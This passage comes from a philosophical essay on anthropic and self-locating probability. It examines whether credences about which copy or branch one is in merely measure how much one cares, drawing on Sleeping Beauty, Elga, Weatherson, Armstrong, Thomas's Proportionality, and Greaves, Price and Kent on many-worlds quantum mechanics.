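A thirder can also share Builes's goal without reaching his answer. She gives each of the three possible awakenings a credence of 1/3, so the expected penalty for her present opinion is ⅓(1 − *h*)² + ⅔*h*², which is smallest at *h* = 1/3. Under a proper scoring rule, aiming at the accuracy of your present opinion always leads back to the credence you began with. A halfer and a thirder may therefore both want their present opinion to be accurate, yet disagree about how likely it is to be accurate.

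The same thing happens when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Kierland and Monton give each world a weight of 1/2 and conclude that her credence in heads should be 1/2, whichever goal she has. Schwarz also favours averaging in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), but he starts from the halfer's credences on waking and so concludes that her credence in heads should rise to 2/3.

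The total is more useful to a defender of the caring view. To calculate it, Beauty needs only the probability of each world and a decision to count every awakening fully. Schwarz objects that totals have absurd implications about splitting. If accuracy scores are positive numbers, splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs would be better than remaining one person with accurate ones. If they are negative, remaining one person with very inaccurate beliefs would be better than splitting into many people with accurate ones. But Beauty's report doesn't change how many times she wakes, so adding a constant to every score would leave 1/3 as her best report. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for using totals to choose a report.

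Averaging accuracy brings back the problem with reference classes. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty wakes on a million successive days if the coin lands tails, but learns the date immediately on every day except Monday and Tuesday. Those two awakenings feel the same as they do in the original problem. If she averages accuracy over all million days, as Schwarz's rule requires, each of them has only a millionth of the weight of the tails world. Her best probability for heads is then about 0.999998. Ackermans calls this absurd, since her later beliefs have nothing to do with what she should think on Monday. He repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that she can't tell apart, but then wonders why she should discount any awakening's accuracy when she looks ahead from Sunday.

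Choosing between total and average inaccuracy need not be a choice about whom to care about. Beauty can understand the difference between "How accurate is this answer likely to be?" and "How inaccurate will all my answers be together?" without caring about anyone. Her goals may explain why she asks one of these questions, but once she has chosen it and settled any credences it requires, she can calculate the best number to report. A stronger test of the caring view would keep the question fixed and change only how much each copy matters.

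### Three to one

In the example with copies in rooms A and B, there is only one world, so the same stated probability minimizes both the total penalty and the average penalty. If both copies state a probability of *q* for "I am in room A", the one in A gets a penalty of (1 − *q*)² and the one in B gets a penalty of *q*². The sum is smallest when *q* = 1/2.

Now suppose that they care three times as much about the accuracy of the copy in A. The weighted sum is 3(1 − *q*)² + *q*². It falls from 1 at *q* = 1/2 to its minimum of 0.75 at *q* = 3/4. So each should announce that he is 75% sure he is in room A.

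One of them could defend his confidence only by saying that it matters more for the man in A to be right. That might be a good reason to announce 75%, but it isn't a reason to think that he is in A. The same distinction applies in cases without copies. Suppose a doctor knows that half of her patients are ill and has to give them all the same estimate of their risk. If she thinks that misleading an ill patient is three times as bad as misleading a healthy one, the same formula gives 75% as the estimate to announce, but she still believes that only half of them are ill.

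The weighting also means that the Brier score is no longer proper, which was its attraction, because a copy can now lower his expected penalty by announcing something other than what he thinks. Suppose that he thinks the two rooms equally likely and wants only to minimise his own penalty, but the researchers triple the penalty in room A. If he announces a probability of *q* for room A, his expected penalty is ½ × 3(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 3/4. A defender of the caring view can deny that he thinks anything apart from the 3/4. But then she can't say that scoring rules draw out honest reports, because a report can be honest only if there is a separate belief for it to match.

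She might say instead that the copies do believe 3/4 and that their only fault is favouritism, which is consistent but misplaces the fault. The favouritism might even be admirable if the man in A had begged them for it or they had promised it to him, but it would still give them no grounds for expecting to see an A on the door.

The defender could also say that only concern for accuracy makes up a credence, not concern for comfort or money. A father might care much more about one child's comfort than another's and still want both to have accurate beliefs. But the argument from betting relied on concern for comfort and money. Ravi cares twice as much about being warm in A, so he bets as if he were two-thirds sure that he was there. If he cares equally about each copy's accuracy, he will report 1/2. Ravi then has two sets of caring weights, and the defender has to explain why the set that makes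 him report truthfully isn't simply what he believes.

### Counting the copies who are right

You could try to show that 3/4 is wrong by repeating the experiment. Suppose researchers copy a man, put one successor in room A and the other in room B, ask each how likely he is to be in A, and then tell him where he is. They then do the same with each successor. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people, each of whom remembers ten reports and ten answers. Of these, 672 remember being in A four, five or six times, and 176 remember being there seven times or more. With more rounds, the share of rounds that almost everyone remembers spending in A approaches one half.

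A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. If all the copies had said 75% in every round, most would find that they had been badly calibrated, but most would find the opposite if they had said 50%.

The reply is that "most" already counts every copy equally. Suppose that in each round the successor in A gets three times the weight of the successor in B. After two rounds, the person who has been in A twice has 9/16 of the weight, the two who have been there once have 3/16 each, and the person who has never been there has 1/16. After ten rounds, the 176 people with seven or more visits to A make up 17% of the copies but have about 78% of the weight. Measured by weight, the typical share of rounds spent in A approaches three-quarters, so the person who said 50% looks badly calibrated. You can't use the frequencies to prove that the copies should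 have equal weight, because you need to decide how to weight the copies before you can say which frequency is typical.

This is right, but the two ways of counting are not equally good measures of how often people were correct. In the first round, one of the two copies is in A, and that would be true even if everybody hated him. Whether he counts for three depends on how much the person counting cares about him.

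The records should also affect a belief in a way that they needn't affect concern. A copy might say 75% in all ten rounds but be in A only five times. If he meant that he was 75% likely to be in A, his record gives him some reason to wonder whether he has been overestimating. The record gives him no reason to change his number if it expressed how much he cared about the man in A being right.

Going from "half of the copies are in A" to "it is 50% likely that I am in A" still requires some principle of indifference between copies. Frequencies also don't settle the dispute about Beauty, because you can count either awakenings or experiments. *Sleeping Beauty* considers a series of experiments in which she can't tell any of her awakenings apart. If she adds up all her penalties, her best report for heads is 1/3 however long the series is. If she averages within each experiment before adding,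 it is always 1/2. If she averages over all the awakenings in the series, it is 1/2 for one experiment and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the series gets longer.

### Armstrong's change of mind

Armstrong once held that questions about anthropic probability have no answer and that only questions about decisions do. In *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), he says instead that there are several questions about anthropic probability, each with its own correct answer.

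He imagines a long series of universes. Each is small or large with equal probability, and a small one contains one copy of you while a large one contains many. Say that the large ones contain nine. The copies then each observe a long string of random bits. Armstrong asks three questions about the series:

- What proportion of your versions are in large universes? The answer is 9/10, as SIA says.
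- What proportion of the universes that contain a version of you are large? The answer is 1/2, as SSA says.
- What proportion of the universes that contain an exact copy of you are large? This depends on how many random bits you have seen. At first the answer is 1/2. After a long string, hardly any universe contains someone who has seen exactly what you have, but a large universe has about nine times the chance of containing such a person, so the answer approaches 9/10.

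None of these answers depends on what anyone values, but a person's values help determine which question she needs to answer to make a decision. A person who cares about the average needs to work out which universe she is in, while a person who cares about the total needs to know where most of the copies are. Armstrong thinks that ADT gave a single recommendation in each case because it automatically selected the relevant question. He now writes that anthropic probabilities exist.

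This concedes a good deal to the objection from reports. If a copy says "nine-tenths" and means the proportion of his versions in large universes, he is right, and he would still be right if he cared about none of them. Someone who says "one half" may be answering another question, so the two needn't disagree. Armstrong can still recommend ADT for making decisions, but he can no longer defend it by saying there is nothing else to know. Schwarz also explains part of the disagreement over Beauty without appealing to what she values, by separating two questions. He thinks 1/2 is the best credence for her to carry over from Sunday, given that she may lose her memory, while the evidence she has on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3.

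Armstrong doesn't accept any one of his questions as the real one. Each has a defect. The second depends on who counts as a version of you, and the answer to the third changes predictably as you see more bits. He suspects that people argue so much about anthropic probability because no simple, stable question matches their intuitive idea of it.

The copies who say 3/4 can't justify that answer by pointing to the variety of questions. Half the copies are in room A whether you count them across the whole series or average the proportions from each universe. You get 3/4 only if you count some copies three times, and a listener who took "75% likely" in the ordinary way would not understand that you meant this.

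But a copy who knows all these proportions still has to decide how confident to be that he is in room A.

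## Evidence and the rules that govern belief

While a young man sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him. His father knows which of the two he raised and loves that one more. This preference isn't an error of reasoning, even if it seems cold towards the duplicate. Both young men remember growing up with the father and know that he has a favourite, but neither has any reason to think himself more likely than the other to be that favourite.

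Concern can be partial in this way without being irrational, but beliefs should be based on evidence. If a self-locating credence only measured how much someone cares, the two sons could each become 90% sure of being the one their father raised just by sharing his preference. Or suppose ten copies of a woman wake up, and one of them is seriously ill but can't yet feel any symptoms. All ten might think a small comfort matters most if it goes to the one who is ill. On the caring view, their compassion would make each of them more confident that she was the ill one.

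### Equal evidence, equal credence

The sons would be breaking the rule that Elga defends with the story of Al and the coin. In its general form, the rule requires equal credence in two situations if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Without the restriction to one world, the rule would require you to be only half sure that you have a body, because a brain in a vat could have experiences just like yours, even if your world contains no such brain. Elga calls this unrestricted version absurd.

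Elga rejects the obvious objection that Al should trust his memories of being Al as a child, because the duplicate has the same memories. He compares Al to O'Leary, who spends a night in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first awakening. When O'Leary wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening, but this gives him no reason to think that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. If the two men trusted their childhood memories in the version where only one of them wakes, whoever woke would be confident that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

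Elga's reasoning is about what the memories are evidence for, and it would be the same whoever Al loved. Before the message arrives, Dr. Evil might think that he doesn't care what happens to any duplicate and so should stay certain that he is Dr. Evil. Elga rejects this reasoning, but on the caring view it would be sound. Dr. Evil's caring measure would be 1 for himself and 0 for the duplicate, so he would be certain that he was on the moon. The duplicate has the same values, so he would be just as certain until he was tortured.

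Someone who cares only about the man on the moon should refuse to surrender wherever he is, as a defender could point out, but he could refuse while thinking it quite likely that he is the duplicate.

Elga is uneasy about one result of his rule. Before any message arrives, Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats on his base, all in the same state of mind as he is and all facing torture if they surrender. When the message arrived, he should be confident that he was one of these brains, so he shouldn't surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands more brains, and he could respond with millions. Someone who treats the weights as measures of concern can stay out of this race by declining to care about brains that people make for such purposes, as Matolcsi does with the competition to build the biggest obelisk. But declining to care about the brains wouldn't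 give Dr. Evil any evidence that he wasn't one of them.

Weatherson accepts that Al should treat the two possibilities alike, but he denies that this justifies a credence of exactly 1/2. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for an exact probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls the first kind of ignorance risk and the second uncertainty, and he thinks a copy who doesn't know which person he is faces uncertainty. He represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If Al's probability of being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the set, and his probability of being the duplicate does too, he has treated the two possibilities alike without settling on 1/2.

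Weatherson thinks that this vagueness can spread to the coin. In his example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating next door, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability for a 2 was 1/6, but now it has to match her probability for the horse, and she has no exact opinion about the horse. Al is in a similar position when only one of the two men wakes, because he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson argues that having no reason to move away from 10% doesn't give him a reason to stay there. Elga may also be assuming his conclusion. Someone who already thought that he was probably Al would take waking as evidence for heads, so waking is irrelevant to the coin only if he started out indifferent about which man he was.

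None of this supports the son who thinks he is probably the favourite. If one probability function in Weatherson's set makes one copy more likely, his symmetry condition requires another function that makes the other copy more likely by the same amount. A son who is 90% sure that he is the favourite violates both this condition and Elga's rule. Elga and Weatherson disagree only about how exact his opinion should be.

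The caring view looks better when there are infinitely many copies. In Weatherson's example, Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and has written a serial number on everyone's left leg in invisible ink. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. But she is certain that she has some number, so her zeros would have to add up to 1, which standard probability theory forbids. Dr. Evil also wipes everyone's memory every fifty years, forever, and records the number of wipes on their right leg. If Morgan supposes that the number on her left leg is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers on her right leg are no larger, so she should be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. If she instead supposes that the number on her right leg is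 68, the same reasoning makes her certain that the number on her left leg is larger.

Concern doesn't have to be equal. Morgan could give half of hers to the original, a quarter to the first duplicate, an eighth to the next and so on, and the shares would add up to 1. But it would be strange for her to conclude from this that she was probably one of the first two. She also doesn't need to treat the numbers as concern to avoid committing herself to either conclusion, because Weatherson's ranges let her do that too.

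### Reading the number on the door

A hundred copies of a man wake up in numbered rooms, and one of them reads "room 3" on his door. His credence that he is in any other room falls to zero. But he has no reason to stop caring about the people in the other rooms, and it would be deeply wrong to stop because he read a number. This is a serious problem for the view that his credence was only a measure of how much he cared about each copy.

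Updateless decision theory offers a reply that keeps the weights fixed. Before anyone reads a door, the man gives each copy a weight of 1/100 and chooses a policy, which lists what to do for each number he might read. Suppose every copy will be offered a bet that wins £5 in room 3 and loses £1 in any other room. Accepting regardless of the number is worth 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 1 = −£0.94. Accepting only if the number is 3 is worth 0.01 × 5 = £0.05, and no other policy does better. The copy who reads "room 3" therefore follows the policy and accepts.

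He acts just as he would if he had become certain that he was in room 3, because what he does on reading "room 3" affects only the bet of the man in room 3. That man's weight multiplies the value of accepting and the value of refusing equally, so its size makes no difference unless it is zero. The other ninety-nine men still have weight, so if the man in room 3 could give up £1 to send £2 to the man in room 7, the best policy would have him do so.

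The method also works for partial information. Suppose a copy can see only that his room number has a single digit. Nine men will do whatever he does, and their total weight is 0.09. Dividing each man's weight by that total gives 1/9, which is also the credence that Bayes' theorem gives to each of the nine rooms. In general, you leave out the copies who would have seen something else and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the copy later forgets what he saw, you include the others again.

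So the caring view can explain why credences change as they do, but only if it redefines credence. A credence has to be a copy's share of your concern among the copies who have your present evidence. It can't simply be how much you care about a copy, because the man in room 7 keeps all of his weight. Your concern then determines only how credence is divided within the group that your evidence picks out. Suppose a copy gives the man in room 3 three times as much weight as anyone else, and then sees that his own room number has a single digit. His credence that he is in room 3 becomes 3/11, which is higher than his evidence allows, even though he has followed the rule for learning perfectly.

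It is also hard to describe how he uses the policy without saying that he has a belief about where he is. He already knew that one of the hundred men would read "room 3", but to use the policy he has to notice that he is the one reading it. A defender can answer that this takes no belief about his location, since even a simple machine could respond differently to each number. But the man seems to find something out, and if he has misread an 8 as a 3, he is wrong about where he is, even though nothing is wrong with how much he cares about anyone.

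A reader raised a similar problem in response to *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. Suppose an altruist sees that a coin has landed tails but still cares about the people in worlds where it landed heads. She is surely now almost certain of tails, so what does that near-certainty measure? The answer suggested in the discussion was that a probability reflects both how much you care about a world and how much you can influence it.

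### Evidence as influence

Matolcsi's account of learning relies on influence too. In the discussion under *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a reader asked how Matolcsi could update on anything after giving up probabilities. He replied that it is a good policy to get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not to bother otherwise, at least for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them. Updating on the absence of dragons just means following this policy and not getting a sword.

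The same idea lies behind his decision to act almost entirely as if he lived in a simple world, although he gives such worlds only 0.1% of his concern. He gives the rest to what he calls mystical distributions, which favour worlds for qualities such as being dramatic or good. His actions here might still affect a more dramatic world, perhaps because a god there is watching how he behaves, but it would be odd for the god to choose a world with simple laws for this purpose. He gives such stories 0.1%, the same share that simplicity gets in his own values, and cuts that to a quarter because they are contrived. His influence through the mystical distributions is then about 0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ = 0.00025, compared with 0.001 through simple worlds, so the mystical distributions account for 20% of his total influence.

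In a world with simple laws, he seems to live at an especially important time, but he can't tell whether he is well placed to help a dramatic world, so he lowers the 20% to 10%. He also has very little idea what would help, so he lowers it again to 1%. He says that "all these numbers are kind of made up", though the conclusion feels roughly right to him.

The first step resembles ordinary learning, since he has observed that the laws look simple. The last step is different, because not knowing how to help people in a dramatic world doesn't make it less likely that you live in one.

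The difference is clearer in his calculation for existing religions. He starts from the same 20% and divides it by 100, because their stories require God to make the world look material and yet send prophets. He then divides by 5, because his unusual opportunity to affect the far future would matter much less if most of these religions were true, and by 3, because they leave out many of the things he cares about most. The result is about 1 in 7,500, which he rounds to roughly 1 in 10,000. The last two divisions make the number fifteen times smaller, though neither is based on a reason to think the religions are false.

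Matolcsi can accept this, since he denies that the result is a probability. It is harder to accept for anyone who uses a calculation like his to explain what a credence is. In this case, winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is lead to different results. A commenter under *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that the two seem to be different things even when their results are equivalent.

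### Wishful thinking

In 2009, a commenter pressed Dai at length on why anyone would give weight to worlds where things go badly if the weights are values. The scientist's preference for simple worlds didn't appeal to the commenter, because he could die in a simple world. If there was no fact about which world is real, he would rather adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything works out for him.

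Dai answered that the commenter didn't actually hold this prior, because he also cares about other worlds and wants his decisions to improve them. Adopting it would be like changing your utility function to give everything infinite utility. You could then call yourself perfectly satisfied, but you would be no closer to anything you wanted before.

The commenter still asked why he should pay special attention to simple worlds, when there are infinitely many worlds where he wins without trying and infinitely many where he wins by covering himself in red body paint. He used to answer "because it works", but he had thought it worked because the real world is simple. Dai asked whether he would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if he had a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai suggested, he already cared more about simple worlds. Dai blamed ordinary wishful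 thinking on evolution, saying that our brains reward us for expecting good things even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning, so we miscalculate what our own priors imply.

The commenter called the lottery question a good point but came back to what he would actually experience. When he was younger, he had tried wishing for things without success. He took this as evidence that he didn't live in a world where wishing works, and admitted that this was rather like saying that only one simple world is real.

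Dai's reply works against someone who is considering a switch to happier weights, since by their current values the switch would make them neglect worlds they care about. The lottery test establishes less, because most people's refusal to buy the tickets fits the obvious explanation, that they expect to lose, just as well as it fits a lack of concern for the worlds where they win.

The reply also depends on what people happen to value. A gambler might give half his concern to worlds where his £1 ticket wins £1,000, although only one ticket in 10,000 wins. He values the ticket at £500, so he buys it. When it loses, he rescales his weights over the remaining worlds and behaves sensibly until the next draw. He will keep buying tickets however often he loses, because half of his remaining concern always goes to worlds where the next one wins. Dai could tell him that his values are unusual, but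 not that he has made a mistake.

Some theories of belief have the same problem. A Bayesian who allows any consistent starting credences has to allow the gambler's too, but she can still say that wanting to win is no reason to expect to win. If credences are values, the gambler's fondness for worlds where he wins could justify his credences. Dai was drawn to the caring view because it makes arbitrary weights acceptable, but that would make the gambler's weights acceptable too.

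### Chances

The gambler example strengthens the complaint in *PSA*, from 2026, that a caring measure is unmotivated. An earlier LessWrong post, *what does probability really mean*, expressed reservations about the caring interpretation but noted that many people seemed to prefer it. In the discussion under *PSA*, its author suggested leaving the probabilities of a quantum coin to physics and using preferences to work out betting odds where necessary, as in Sleeping Beauty.

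His own proposal is to drop the weights and add up everything across all possible realities, using arithmetic in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. One reader objected that counting can't replace probabilities even for a biased coin, whose two outcomes aren't equally likely. He replied that you could use integrals within a universe instead of counting. But he concedes that an infinite sum can depend on the order of its terms, so there may still be an arbitrary choice to make.

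A coin's bias doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so objective chances are a promising source of rules for belief. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, uses them to work out what people should believe about their own location. He starts from Lewis's Principal Principle, that your credence in something should usually match its objective chance when you know that chance.

The principle can fail for claims that use words like "I" and "this". In one of Thomas's examples, a fair coin toss determines which twin goes into which of two sheds, and then both twins forget who they are. Whichever twin you are, there was a 1/2 chance that you would be in this shed, yet you are certain that you are in it. Thomas therefore applies the principle only to claims about what the world is like, such as how a coin landed. He also requires your evidence to pick out exactly one person and time in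 each world it leaves open. Your credence should then match the chance, whichever person and time your evidence picks out.

When Beauty wakes, her evidence doesn't meet this condition, because it fits two awakenings if the coin landed tails. Learning that it was Monday would leave one awakening in each world, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2, as Elga also argued. This makes heads-and-Monday as likely as tails-and-Monday. If she learned instead that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails, that would also leave one awakening in each world. Her credence in heads should again be 1/2, so heads-and-Monday must be as likely as tails-and-Tuesday. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3. Elga argued for 1/3 by assuming that the two tails awakenings deserve equal credence, whereas Thomas derives this from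 the chances.

The same reasoning applies to the favourite son. Suppose each young man is 75% sure that he is the one his father raised, and the researchers have also tossed a fair coin. One of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is the favourite, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads then rises to

(½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼) = ¾,

so a preference for one son has made him think that a fair coin probably landed heads. On Thomas's principle, his credence in heads should still be 1/2, which is possible only if he thought himself equally likely to be either man.

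A son who cared three times as much about the favourite as about the duplicate could still sensibly pay up to 75p for a coupon that pays £1 on heads, because the favourite would get the money if the coin landed heads and the duplicate would bear the cost if it landed tails.

Weatherson could resist Thomas's argument at the same point where he resists Elga's. The either-or information connects the coin to a question on which the son may have no exact opinion, so perhaps his opinion about the coin should become vague too. Thomas claims only that his argument isn't directly open to such worries. He replaces a premise about symmetry with one about chance, and Weatherson could doubt that the chance still settles what the son should believe.

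Thomas also proves a general rule that he calls Proportionality. Given your evidence, your confidence that you have some feature should equal the expected number of people with your evidence who have the feature, divided by the expected number of people with your evidence. (He counts one person at two times as two.) Beauty can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1½ awakenings in total and half an awakening after heads, so her credence in heads should be ½ divided by 1½, or 1/3. Proportionality is the formula for implied probability with every copy's caring weight set to 1. A Beauty who adds up her awakenings therefore bets at odds that match the credences Thomas recommends, unlike one who averages them. But Thomas's equal weights come from treating every way of locating yourself as equally good for applying the Principal Principle, not from impartial concern.

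Thomas's argument is awkward for people who apply the caring view only to the split between copies. They already accept that known chances should guide their beliefs about coins. If Thomas is right, the same principle also determines their self-locating credences in these cases, whatever they care about.

Thomas's principle has some uncomfortable consequences. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it lasts for 100 quadrillion. Thomas thinks that someone who knows she is the 70 billionth person should give each outcome 1/2. But before she knew her place in the order, she should have favoured the longer future by a million to one. This doesn't trouble him, because nobody is ever so ignorant about herself. He is less satisfied with the consequences in a very large universe, which may contain exact duplicates of you and your surroundings.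 Even ordinary evidence would then not identify a single person. If one outcome came with a million times as many of your duplicates as another, your odds on it against the other should be a million times the ratio of their chances. Thomas accepts this, but notes that you can still give a fair coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads as long as the toss doesn't affect how many duplicates you can expect to have.

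Thomas grants that talk of chance seems out of place when scientists compare the plausibility of rival theories. For such cases, he suggests imagining what an angel in heaven would find plausible before looking out at the universe. The angel already knows where he is, so his judgments could play the part that chances play for a coin. But the angel has no chances on which to base his judgments of how plausible each theory is.

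## Testing physical theories if the weights are only caring

Thomas's angel has to judge theories before he looks at the universe, but scientists can look first, and they assume that what they see is evidence for some theories and against others. If the weights on copies only measure how much we care about each copy, it's hard to explain why observations should be evidence at all. Philosophers of physics have already debated this problem in quantum mechanics, because on the many-worlds interpretation everybody has a huge number of successors.

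### Caring about branches

Quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so a result with an amplitude of 1/2 has a probability of 1/4. In textbook accounts, only one result occurs. In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work in 1957, they all occur. The measurement splits the world into branches, and for each result there is a successor of the experimenter who sees it. Each branch still has a squared amplitude, called its weight, but it's no longer clear what the weight is a probability of.

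In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Hilary Greaves (2003) proposed that the weights measure how much an agent should care about each successor. In her example, Alice is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down, and she knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down". Greaves holds that you can be uncertain about something only if you think there is a fact about it that you don't know, and Alice knows all the facts. So Greaves concludes that Alice should be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down", though no successor will see both.

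Alice still has to make decisions. Suppose she hates olives and likes chocolate, and someone offers her a form before a spin measurement. If she signs it, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, neither will eat anything. If olives count as −1, chocolate as +1 and going without as 0, and the spin-down branch has weight *w*, signing is worth *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1, so she should sign if *w* is more than 1/2. Someone who expected only one result would do the same calculation with probabilities. On Greaves's account, Alice signs because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

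David Deutsch and David Wallace had offered a proof that a rational agent's weights must follow the Born rule. Greaves found that the proof assumes you should be indifferent between two ways of making the same measurement even if they produce different patterns of branching, which is hard to justify without uncertainty. She therefore accepts the Born rule as something close to a basic principle of rational action. She thinks the obvious alternative, caring equally about every branch, makes no sense because there is no definite number of branches. Dividing the world into branches slightly differently can change their number enormously while leaving the total weight of each result almost the same.

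In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Huw Price (2008) gives the proposal qualified support but asks why a branch's weight should affect how much we care about the people in it. He imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that the surgeons will replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy. He doesn't want a new leg if it leaves his twin without one, and he minds just as much if the twin wakes up in a branch with very low weight. We normally discount an unlikely victim because he probably won't exist, but the twin in the low-weight branch certainly will. Price's reaction suggests that the weights may not be a good guide to concern.

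### Why do the data support the theory?

Physicists accept quantum mechanics largely because results occur about as often as the Born rule predicts. Suppose a theory gives "up" a weight of 0.8, and you measure 100 particles and see about 80 ups. If many worlds is true, every possible sequence of 100 results occurs somewhere. Sequences with between 70 and 90 ups have about 99% of the weight. But if you count each sequence as one branch, only about 4 in 100,000 are in that range. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) points out that, in general, almost all observers see results that disfavour the Born rule if you use simple counting. It uses simple counting as an example of how much depends on the choice of measure, but doesn't recommend it.

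If the weights were probabilities, you could say you had been very likely to see about 80 ups, but if they are measures of concern, you can only say you cared most about the successors who would see about 80. It isn't obvious why turning out to be one of the people you cared most about should be evidence for a theory.

Greaves conjectured that caring is enough to test physical theories. Suppose you are equally confident in two many-worlds theories, one of which gives "up" a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.5. Before a measurement, your betting odds on "up" combine your confidence in each theory with your concern for each successor, and come to ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. (These mixed numbers are called quasi-credences.) If you see "up" and update as you would with ordinary probabilities, your confidence in the first theory rises to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. After eight ups and two downs in total,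 it is about 0.87.

Greaves adapts a Dutch book argument to justify updating like this. An agent who changes his confidence by some other rule will accept one bet before the measurement and two more afterwards that together lose him money on every branch. She also says that we have no other account of how data could support a branching theory, and that it would be suspicious if nothing could. But she admits that her Dutch book doesn't work against an agent who says the result is irrelevant to the theory and doesn't change his confidence.

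Price argues in *Probability in the Everett World* that believers in many worlds ought to be agents of this kind. Such a believer sees "up" and infers that "down" has occurred on another branch. Both theories predicted that both outcomes would occur, so his credence stays at 1/2 however many particles he measures.

The same reasoning has a stranger effect when one theory has only one world. If a one-world theory treats "up" and "down" as equally likely, any particular sequence of ten results has a probability of 1/1,024. A many-worlds theory implies that someone is certain to see that sequence, so any ten results multiply the odds in favour of many worlds by 1,024. Greaves calls this updating method Naive Conditionalization. In *On the Everettian Epistemic Problem* (2007), which Price quotes from a 2006 version, she presumes that its consequences are enough to refute it. *Does the Actuality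 of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly warns that if the mere existence of a low-weight branch counted as strong support, the many-worlds interpretation could accommodate every anomaly too easily.

Price thinks Naive Conditionalization may be right, and supports it with a version of Sleeping Beauty. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes on one of five days, which the researchers pick at random. If it lands tails, she wakes on all five and forgets each waking. Suppose she learns that it is Thursday. She was certain to be awake on Thursday after tails but had only a one in five chance after heads, so the odds seem to be five to one in favor of tails. In the quantum version, people in one group branch into five successors, each of whom wakes on a different day, while people in the other group wake once, on a day taken from a list of random numbers. Someone who learns that it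 is Thursday seems to have as good a reason to think he is in the branching group. Price concludes that the problem is with many worlds, since anything would confirm a theory on which everything happens.

As Price recognises, a halfer would reject the first step and say that learning the day leaves the odds even. Thirders can also avoid the conclusion by counting a successor on a branch of weight 1/5 as a fifth of a person. Both groups can then expect the same amount of someone to be awake on Thursday, so the day is no evidence either way. Greaves finds it natural to talk this way, and says that low-weight successors are just as real as the others but that there is "less of them". However, the weight would then be a fact about how much of you there is on a branch, and the day would be the same evidence whether or not you cared about anyone there.

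### Kent's invented multiverses

Greaves and Wayne Myrvold later developed a general account of how agents could learn about branching theories from data. They adapted Savage's axioms so that an agent who obeys them assigns weights to branches and updates on what she sees. In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) tested their procedure on multiverses he invented.

In the first one, whenever someone presses a red button, her universe disappears and two successors replace it, one with a 0 printed on a tape and the other with a 1. The branches have no weights, but the inhabitants think they do and try to discover them. They treat each press as a repetition of the same experiment, and become more and more confident that the weights match the frequencies on their own tape. After 100 presses, people who have seen 70 zeros conclude that the weight of a 0 is about 0.7. They know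 that other people have seen other frequencies, but by their own weights, nearly all of the importance belongs to branches like theirs, so they consider their theory confirmed. People who have seen other frequencies, such as 20 zeros, confirm different theories by the same reasoning, and all of these theories are false because the branches have no weights.

It's a little unfair to blame the procedure for this, since the inhabitants never consider the true theory, that there are no weights. A scientist in a single universe could also find a probability where there was no law. Kent replies that the lone scientist's theory would at least fit all the results that exist, while the inhabitants of the multiverse disregard results they know other people have seen.

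Greaves and Myrvold suspect a double standard, because nobody has fully explained how data support claims about ordinary probabilities either. Kent responds with a way to test one-world theories without relying on probability. A scientist who calls a coin fair claims that no description of the tosses is much shorter than a list of the results. If 99% of a long series of tosses were heads, a much shorter description would exist, and the claim would be false. A believer in many worlds can't make such a claim about the results as a whole, because every possible list occurs on some branch.

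Kent describes two more multiverses, which are the most useful for the question about caring. In both, the inhabitants live in simulations. In the replicating multiverse, each press produces three identical simulations with a 0 and one with a 1. In the other, each press produces one of each, but everyone in the 0 simulation feels everything three times as intensely, and doesn't notice because their memories become more intense too. If you were dividing benefits between the two results in either multiverse, you could reasonably give the 0 result a weight of 3/4 and the 1 result a weight of 1/4.

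The tapes are very different, though. After 100 presses in the replicating multiverse, about 99% of the simulations contain at least 65 zeros, so nearly everyone who follows the procedure comes close to 3/4. In the multiverse with intense feelings, fewer than one simulation in 500 contains that many, and nearly everyone gets the weights wrong. Kent concludes that a caring measure is different from his "explanatory counting measure", from which you could infer where you are likely to find yourself. Only the counting measure could explain the frequencies you see. He credits David Albert with the related point that a good reason for acting as though the world were a certain way doesn't show that it is that way.

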